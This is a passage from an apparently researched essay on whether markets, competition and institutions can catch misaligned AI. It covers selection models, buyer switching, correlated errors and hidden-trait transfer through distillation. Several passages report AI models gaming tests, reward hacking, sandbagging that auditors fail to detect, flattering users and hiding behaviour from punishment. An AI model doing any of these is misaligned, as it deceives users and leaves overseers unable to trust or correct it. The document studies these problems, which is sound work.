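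Sharing agents can defend themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones, but the simplest version of this rule doesn't last. While everyone shares, an agent that stops checking its partners loses nothing. Once enough agents have stopped checking, selfish agents can find partners again. A stricter rule that also excludes anyone who fails to enforce it can keep out a few selfish agents, but only while the enforcers are a large majority. If enforcers share half their output, they must make up more than two-thirds of the population to grow faster than selfish agents. Below that level, they lose too much by refusing to trade.

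Chassang also ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a short written constitution, which it could revise after every round. The table gives averages over ten runs for each set of starting rules.

| Starting rules | Beer given to humans | As a share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
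| Also refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Share less and refuse less when others share little | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Sharing declined under every set of rules, averaging about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds under the first three. The agents' commitments to humans became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about growth and which seeds yielded most, but the agents rarely became openly selfish. The flexible rules in the last row did best because agents relaxed them when enforcement would have hurt their own growth.

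The speed of the decline is not a forecast, because Chassang saved money by replacing 40 farms in every round and having the language model rewrite principles often. The agents could also read each other's constitutions, whereas a real agent might have an admirable constitution and ignore it. Chassang adds that this kind of mutual policing cannot work if a few producers come to control most production.

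### When people reward alignment selectively

People still decide which AI systems receive money and computing power. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when those decisions would favour aligned systems. In their model, an aligned system spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. People judge each system's alignment correctly with probability *s*, and they give the systems they believe are aligned a reward worth a fraction *B* of a system's normal growth.

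If normal growth counts as 1, an aligned system grows on average by 1 − *c* + *sB*. A self-directed system grows by 1 + (1 − *s*)*B*, because people sometimes reward it by mistake. The difference is (2*s* − 1)*B* − *c*. If *r* stands for 2*s* − 1 and people do better than guessing, selection favours full alignment when

*rB* ≥ *c*.

The table shows how large the reward must be if alignment costs a system 10 per cent of its resources.

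| Share of systems judged correctly (*s*) | *r* | Smallest sufficient reward (*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% of normal growth |
| 90% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100% |
| 50% | 0 | No reward is large enough |

The quantity *r* plays much the same role as the detection probability in the reputation condition. The auditors in the sandbagging game classified models about as well as random guessing would, so their *r* was close to zero. Rewards from people like them would not favour aligned systems, however large the rewards were. General prosperity would not favour aligned systems either if people spent the extra money on AI of every kind, because an aligned system that made people richer would then benefit its self-directed rivals as much as itself.

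If the rewards are too small, selection can still favour some helpful behaviour as insurance. A failure in shared software or hardware can disable every copy of a model at once, and people may choose to restore the systems that have helped them. Lo and Zhao find that this incentive is weak when such failures are rare. If they occur in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of resources, at most a fifth of a model's copies will behave helpfully. Even that fraction requires perfect judgement from people and a model that can't restore itself. No copies will behave helpfully if people judge correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time, or if the model's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide.

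Selective rewards may also not last, because judging AI systems takes effort and everyone benefits when they are aligned, so each person would prefer to leave the judging to others. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans over many generations, which is far too slow to matter for AI in the next few decades. The same free-riding could appear much sooner among companies, which can cut their testing budgets and rely on other customers to find the flaws. Punishment also has limits, because when people judge imperfectly, very harsh penalties can favour systems that hide their behaviour over systems that comply.

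A companion model suggests that occasional punishment might leave misbehaviour in place. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers copies of an agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards task completion in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. If every copy always pursues the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. The population that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies pursuing the task and 20 per cent following the rule. Real markets are much less drastic, since a model that disappoints its users in one period usually survives to the next. But the example shows that selection can produce systems that follow a rule only about as often as the environment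 rewards doing so.

### Competition between developers

Competition also affects how carefully developers work before they have anything to sell. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

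If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

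This is nearly the opposite of Hanson's expectation that many rival suppliers will keep AI safe. Both could be right about different risks. Rivalry lets customers switch when a product fails them, but they cannot compare the chances that two developers will cause a catastrophe. In the race model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk because they spend some of those resources on safety, so the model does not imply that governments should simply restrict developers' resources. A firm that credibly commits to going more slowly can also persuade its rivals to slow down.

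*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how quickly to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they cannot see each other's capabilities.

### What each model assumes people can see

| Model | Who or what does the selecting | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
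| Pinter | Prices, which change what agents gain from useful work | Owners know what their agents want but cannot control them |
| Collina and colleagues | Users, who decide which models to believe or use | How each model responds, or how much good it will do them |
| Chassang | Other AI agents, which can refuse to trade | Each other's written rules |
| Lo and Zhao | People who supply money and computing power | Whether a system is aligned, with some mistakes |
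| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The race to be first | Buyers' knowledge plays no part in the main results |

The more optimistic results depend on good information. Users get nearly the full benefit of an aligned model when they understand how each of several models behaves, and aligned systems outgrow self-directed ones when people can tell them apart. Subtle misalignment is a difficult case because buyers usually can't do either. Of these economic models, Lo and Zhao's shows the effect of mistakes most directly, because any fall in accuracy raises the reward needed for alignment.

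Good information is not always enough to weed out misaligned AI systems, though. In Pinter's model, owners know exactly what their agents want and use them anyway, because firms cannot produce anything without AI. If firms could return to human workers or buy from a more trustworthy supplier, the same knowledge might drive the worst agents out.

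## Could a flaw outlast the model that carries it?

A flaw could outlast the model that carries it if each new version acquires it again, or if buyers can't easily give up the systems that have it.

### How quickly models disappear

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that programmers criticised for special-casing tests, lasted about a year. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired it in February 2026, and the later models it has retired lasted 12 to 14 months. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. Lifespans vary more in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, where GPT-5 is scheduled for retirement in December 2026, after 16 months, and one version of GPT-4 in October 2026, after 40 months.

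When a developer switches a model off, any flaw unique to that model disappears for every customer at once, whereas asbestos has to be removed building by building. Some customers don't have to switch to a replacement themselves. Databricks, which sells access to other companies' models, announced that from 19 November 2026 it would automatically redirect requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to a newer version.

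### How often buyers switch

Buyers can also leave a model before it is retired. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one interface, so customers can often switch by changing a few lines of code. The leading model typically held its position for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 did not exist ten months earlier, and four months earlier they had a fifth of the market.

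OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, who probably switch more readily than other firms. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms using Microsoft's Azure service. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still used a single model for over 90 per cent of their work.

Ramp, which handles spending for American businesses, can see which suppliers its customers pay. *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4 per cent of OpenAI's business customers cancelled each month, as did about the same share of Anthropic's. At that rate, 39 per cent would leave within a year. In January 2026, Ramp found no sign that businesses were replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, because 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers paid for both. By May, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but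 no clear winner* (2026), 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Either switching became common that spring, or the later figure includes customers who also kept their old supplier.

Many individuals use more than one chatbot too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 170 fairly tech-savvy users, found that 82 per cent used at least two.

These figures are good evidence that most buyers can leave, but they don't record why anyone left. Many customers probably just wanted a cheaper or more capable model.

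Buyers also have fewer suppliers to choose from than the number of models suggests. OpenRouter had listed more than 650 models by December 2025. Most were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but these accounted for less than 30 per cent of usage. Only ten companies made the remaining models. Large firms building AI agents are concentrated among even fewer suppliers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 68 per cent of 162 firms surveyed in August relied mainly on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

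### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Switching models gets rid of a flaw only if the new model doesn't share it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

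Some of this agreement has an innocent explanation. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will both appear to make the same error. People also make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which programs written by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. It also cites a recent test of 12 AI models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been unrelated.

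The benefit of switching depends on the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose that both models get a share *p* of questions wrong and that the correlation is *ρ*. The new model will then repeat this share of the old model's errors:

*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.40 between models from different families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. The table uses these correlations for models that get 10 per cent of questions wrong.

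| Correlation between errors | Share of the old model's errors that the new one repeats |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 10% |
| 0.40 (different families) | 46% |
| 0.68 (copies of the same model) | 71% |

A customer who switches to a different model family would avoid just over half of the old errors but would run into about as many new ones.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting probably exaggerates the similarity, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50 per cent chance will have the same error whatever happens. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Switching between some models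 evidently helps much more than switching between others, and a buyer can't tell which switches will help by counting suppliers.

These studies measured mistakes, and models might share misaligned habits more or less often than they share mistakes. Flattery, at least, is common to many models, since the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested came from several companies.

### How a new model could acquire an old flaw

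*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that models make similar mistakes because they learn from much the same internet text, have similar designs and receive similar training on human feedback. Two companies that reward answers people like could therefore both produce a sycophantic model without copying each other.

Automatic grading could reinforce shared flaws. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and if both make the same mistake, the grader marks it correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A developer that trained a model with such a grader would reward the shared mistake, and if several developers used the same grader, they could all reward it.

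Developers also train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, in a process called distillation. A student trained on flattering answers will learn to flatter. A developer can try to remove such answers before training, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a student model on the numbers, and the student also began to prefer owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning. It also worked with computer code and written reasoning, and it could transmit misalignment. However, it did not work when the teacher and student came from different base models.

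A toy example shows why the base model matters. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *b*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *b* to 1, so it writes 1 instead of 0. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to write 1 as well. Both weights affect its output equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls from the number alone. An unrelated student might instead write *a* − *b*. Learning to write 1 would then change *b* to −0.5, and the student would like owls less than before.

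Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it is uneven. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a student model on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student of a neutral teacher. Ministral 8B, another company's model, showed almost no effect for any trait.

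Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the training technique and the model's instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had no instructions. The effect vanished when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on.

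Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while adjusting all the weights. They even got it between unrelated models, though it was much weaker in that case. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

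Subliminal learning is therefore a more plausible way for a flaw to pass between versions of one company's model than between rival companies' models. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often continue training from an earlier version's weights or train a new version on its predecessor's output. Developers may also be able to remove inherited traits. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared how different training datasets changed a model's weights. They used what those changes had in common to identify and suppress hidden animal preferences, without knowing in advance which animal to look for and with almost no loss of performance.

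### How buyers become tied to AI

Redirecting software to another AI supplier may take minutes, but adapting everything built around the old model can take much longer. *The model deprecation cliff* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes how companies adjust their instructions, software and tests to one model's quirks. When the model changes, the service can deteriorate for weeks without an error message.

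Adapting to a flaw can make a better model look worse. If a builder's staff know that a model's cost estimates are 10 per cent too low, they add 10 per cent. If they keep doing this with an accurate replacement, their quotes will be too high, and they might blame the new model.

Agents tie a company more closely to its AI provider because they need access to its accounts, email and customer records, and someone has to test each connection. Google and Microsoft also bundle AI with office software, and Ramp considers this bundling the main source of lock-in in the market. A company that doesn't pay for its AI separately has fewer occasions to compare it with alternatives.

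Stored memory makes it harder for people to leave a chatbot they have grown attached to, because they may also lose years of context. It can also pass a flaw on to the next chatbot. If a flattering chatbot has recorded that a user's business plan is excellent, a replacement that inherits the record may start from the same judgement. Faulty code can also stay in a company's systems long after the model that wrote it has been replaced.

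Staff may also forget how to do the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. Patients or workloads may have changed too, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. If they did, a clinic could still switch AI suppliers, but it would find it harder to work without AI or notice its mistakes. Many companies could eventually face the same difficulty, since more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

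### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

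Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the report as warning that removing these models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But those estimates come from the report's comparison with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. For AI models, the chairs write only that replacement "can take months of work", though a company would first have to find every copy.

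The report also has a political purpose. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announces it under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairs want the government to support American alternatives, which gives them a reason to make Chinese models sound hard to remove. The chairs' point about untraceable copies is sound, but it applies equally to open-weight models from any country.

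People keep using older open-weight models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes a 2026 sample of requests for popular open-weight models. Almost a third of the requests went to two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, which date from around the start of 2025. But anyone with the weights and enough skill can retrain such a model to remove a flaw.

### Which could last for decades?

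The table compares how long different things have lasted so far.

| What persists | Lifetime so far | What would end it | Could it last for decades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that its developer runs | Usually 1 to 3 years | The developer switches it off | Very unlikely |
| A downloaded model | A few years | Every user replaces their copy | Possibly, in neglected systems |
| A trait | At least 4 years for sycophancy and 10 for reward hacking | Developers notice it and stop training from producing it | Yes |
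| A training method | 9 years for modern training on human preferences | Developers find a better method | Yes |

Anthropic was already testing for sycophancy in 2022, and no leading model from that year is still in general use. Reward hacking is older. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points instead. Like a modern coding agent, that program was trained to earn a score, but the two have almost nothing else in common.

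Inheritance alone probably could not preserve a trait for decades. Suppose that a flaw affects *x* per cent of a model's answers, that each new version keeps a fraction *t* of it, and that training adds another *c* percentage points. The flaw then affects this percentage of the next version's answers:

*tx* + *c*.

If each version keeps 80 per cent of the flaw (*t* = 0.8) and training adds nothing to it, only 11 per cent of the flaw remains after ten versions. But if training adds 2 percentage points each time (*c*), the flaw settles at *c*/(1 − *t*), or 10 per cent of answers, however common it was at the start. If developers halve the share each version inherits, so that *t* falls to 0.4, the flaw still settles at about 3 per cent, so to get rid of it they have to change the training that produces it.

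Training methods can certainly last for decades. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights, became popular in 1986, and developers still use it. Backpropagation doesn't favour any particular flaw, but rewarding models for answers that people like does directly favour flattery. Developers would probably abandon that method quickly if a rival found one that produced better models and made more money. They would have much less reason to switch if the only improvement was something customers couldn't see or didn't want.

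### Are decades the wrong unit?

If AI keeps improving at its present speed, forecasts about the 2040s may be almost meaningless. Powerful AI systems could find and correct hidden flaws within a few years, or a misaligned system could do irreversible damage before buyers could react. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a flaw doesn't have to last for decades to be dangerous.

If developers can find a flaw, how long it lasts is better measured in new versions than in years. If each version has a 20 per cent chance of removing the flaw, it has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten versions. Ten versions take ten years at one a year, but two years at five a year. If the flaw is so well hidden that each version has only a 1 per cent chance of removing it, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten, however quickly developers release them.

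Faster progress doesn't speed up every kind of evidence, though. If an AI tutor slightly weakens children's ability to think for themselves, the effect may take ten years to show, because children won't grow up any faster. Before anyone saw the result, developers would have trained ten more tutors at one version a year, or fifty at five a year.

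## Is evidence about AI harms reaching buyers undistorted?

When a harm takes years to appear, buyers depend on researchers to find it and on sellers not to hide or obscure the findings. For decades, tobacco companies obscured findings about the harms of smoking. AI companies also fund research and political activity, but unlike tobacco companies, they openly admit that their products could be dangerous.

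### Data and research funding

Tobacco companies never controlled the most important evidence against cigarettes, because researchers like Doll and Hill could ask hospital patients about their smoking. AI developers have more control, since they hold the records of what their systems tell hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders can test a chatbot by talking to it, but they can't see how it affects its users as a whole.

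*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that technology companies routinely collect data on their users, so they may notice harm sooner than most firms would. But the companies' scientists generally need permission to publish. Most of the paper's examples come from social media. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook, now Meta, included internal research on how Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. Four Meta employees have since alleged that the company deleted evidence of harm to children from its virtual reality research. Meta says any deletions would have protected the children's privacy.

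Technology companies also fund academics, as tobacco companies did. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of 267 computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 per cent). If student grants and past jobs are also counted, 32 of those 33 had some financial tie to such a company.

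These percentages leave out everyone whose funding was unknown, so the true share with company money among all 267 could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. The companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists, because the figure for AI researchers in general was also 58 per cent.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding affects research whatever the funder's motive, because academics who need grants will tend to choose questions that funders like. They do not claim that the companies intend to influence academics, and they note that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only because lawsuits exposed their documents. Google has used similar reasoning, questioning a critic's work because a rival, Oracle, had funded the critic.

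A later study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), found that companies had funded about 10 per cent of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies had funded 51 per cent. The earlier study found a much larger role for company money, but the two results are compatible because it counted any award in a researcher's career rather than the funding of single papers. The later study also relied on the papers' acknowledgements, which can miss research by a company's own staff. Still, AI companies have far less control over academic research than Kehoe's sponsors had over the study of leaded petrol.

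### Political money

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 US elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to these and similar groups at more than $180 million by late September. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

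Much of the AI industry's political money went to opposing sides, whereas tobacco companies presented a united front. The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

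The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary in New York. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Buyers could use this information, so a campaign against such laws could keep evidence from them without disputing any of it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

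The money bought little in the general election. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. However, Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

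Lobbying attracts less attention than elections but may achieve more. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they don't show how much went towards opposing or supporting safety rules.

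### How companies treat insiders who speak out

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the dangers continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

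Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. At Brown & Williamson, by contrast, the chief lawyer acknowledged only in private that nicotine was addictive.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Robinson thinks this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable, and that developers should plan as carefully as operators of nuclear power stations do. His objection applies to Barnett and colleagues' case for releasing AI and fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI replied that it was tightening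 security and would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

Coxon and Robinson objected mainly to haste and lack of care, not to hidden evidence. The treatment of some other employees looks more like the tobacco industry's. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public.

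Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI also parted with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The information allegedly went to an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). Companies have legitimate secrets, and the public does not know what the researchers shared. But Brown & Williamson also relied on confidentiality when it sued Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, in 1995. Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, it may make the remaining staff more reluctant to talk to outsiders about safety.

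### Are the companies' warnings a plot?

AI developers differ most from tobacco companies in what they tell the public. Cigarette makers denied that smoking was dangerous, but AI developers have published evidence that their own models cheat, flatter users and break into other companies' computers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning was "progressively diminishing". About three weeks later, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests.

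Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that give them. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion:

- The warnings are advertising, because an AI system that could kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business.
- They distract the public from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use.
- They are a bid for regulation that only a few large companies could satisfy.

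He rejects all three. He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who also began campaigning, did not work for a major AI company.

Alexander also points out that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander also thinks the warnings would be an incredibly stupid plot. Events in 2026 lend this some support. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated public hostility, and he blamed that hostility partly on products that might "maybe kill us all".

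This is a strong case that the fear is sincere, at least for Amodei, but it is less conclusive about whether the companies benefit. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win corporate customers, and a sincere person can still support rules that happen to suit their employer. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture the proposed regulations because it originated them. One leader's sincerity is also weak evidence about a whole company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed Amodei's call to slow down, while its president finances the network that wants light regulation.

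Another critic, Nick Couldry, writes in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) that the recent fears "were not hype", but he thinks the warnings miss the underlying cause, the pursuit of profit. He notes that Pachocki proposed pacing AI's self-improvement rather than halting it because OpenAI had to remain competitive.

The claim about distraction is hard to test, but it points to a problem that Alexander's arguments don't resolve. A warning about extinction in ten years doesn't help a customer judge whether today's chatbot gives slightly poor mortgage advice. A company can be completely honest about the risk of extinction while publishing very little about everyday flaws like bad advice.

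### Doubt, selective disclosure and honest disagreement

Manufacturing doubt means creating it on purpose, and nobody has made public an AI company document comparable to the memo in which a tobacco company called doubt its product. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public did not see the tobacco industry's papers until decades after the industry wrote them.

There is better evidence of selective disclosure, in which everything a company publishes may be true but the overall picture is misleading. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. It found that the companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias once people were using the systems. It also found significant gaps in research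 on health care, finance, and persuasive or addictive features. Developers may find problems easier to fix before release, so this pattern doesn't prove that they meant to hide anything.

Companies can also apply different standards to good and bad news. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Meta research in which improvements in well-being counted as real if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10 per cent of the time. In a study of the 2020 election, leaving Meta's platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. Meta and its academic partners treated this result as not significant after a stricter correction, although it would have passed the 10 per cent threshold.

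Much of the argument about AI is neither of these things. Greenblatt finds current models seriously misaligned, while other researchers with equally good access think they are mostly well behaved. LeCun still isn't worried about extinction. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so he has an interest in saying this, but he said much the same years ago. If Amodei's early warnings are evidence that he is sincere, LeCun's consistency is evidence that he is sincere too.

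Honest disagreement can still delay buyers for as long as a campaign of doubt. Suppose that a flaw is either serious or trivial, and that experts initially consider these equally likely. A typical study finds harm 60 per cent of the time if the flaw is serious and 40 per cent of the time if it is trivial. Each study that finds harm therefore multiplies the odds that the flaw is serious by

0.6/0.4 = 1.5,

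and each study that doesn't find harm divides them by 1.5. To be 95 per cent sure, experts need odds of 19 to 1. Studies that find harm must then outnumber the others by eight, because 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the flaw really is serious, their lead grows by an average of 0.2 per study, so reaching eight takes 40 studies on average. At four studies a year, that is ten years of disagreement without anyone lying.

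Selective disclosure could make the delay permanent. If companies ran 100 of these studies on a serious flaw and withheld half of those that found harm, they would publish about 30 that found harm and 40 that did not. Readers who didn't know about the missing studies would conclude the flaw was trivial, and more studies published in the same way would make them more confident.

AI models also change faster than researchers can study them. By the time *Science* published Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, developers had replaced most of the models tested. A developer can then truthfully say that nobody has shown the same harm in its current model. Cigarettes changed much less, so studies from the 1950s still applied to the cigarettes of the 1970s.

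A company can also prolong an honest disagreement by funding researchers who already doubt that its product is harmful, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. In heart research, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that medicines for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and these scientists often became prominent in their field.

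Most buyers can't tell whether experts who doubt a harm are sincere. Smokers in the 1960s who thought the link with cancer was unproven would have had the same reason to keep smoking even if every sceptical scientist had been sincere. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot, or whose business depends on a coding agent, can now find respected researchers who think the danger is small. Judge Kessler could rule against the tobacco companies because they had denied what they knew, but that reason wouldn't apply to a company that sincerely doubts the harm.

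## Can liability, insurance and independent testing catch what buyers miss?

When buyers can't or won't reject a harmful product, other institutions sometimes help to remove it or make it safer. Courts can make a seller pay for the harm it causes, including harm to people who aren't its customers. Insurers can charge risky firms more, which gives them a reason to become safer before anything goes wrong. Independent testers can tell buyers about flaws that buyers wouldn't have found themselves, as the restaurant grade cards did for diners in Los Angeles. Governments can also ban a product that people still want to buy, which is how leaded petrol finally disappeared.

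Liability worked far better than reputation or competition in the credence-goods experiment, but the sellers had no way to escape it. Real companies can sometimes escape liability, as the case of Character.AI shows.

### From the first lawsuit to bankruptcy

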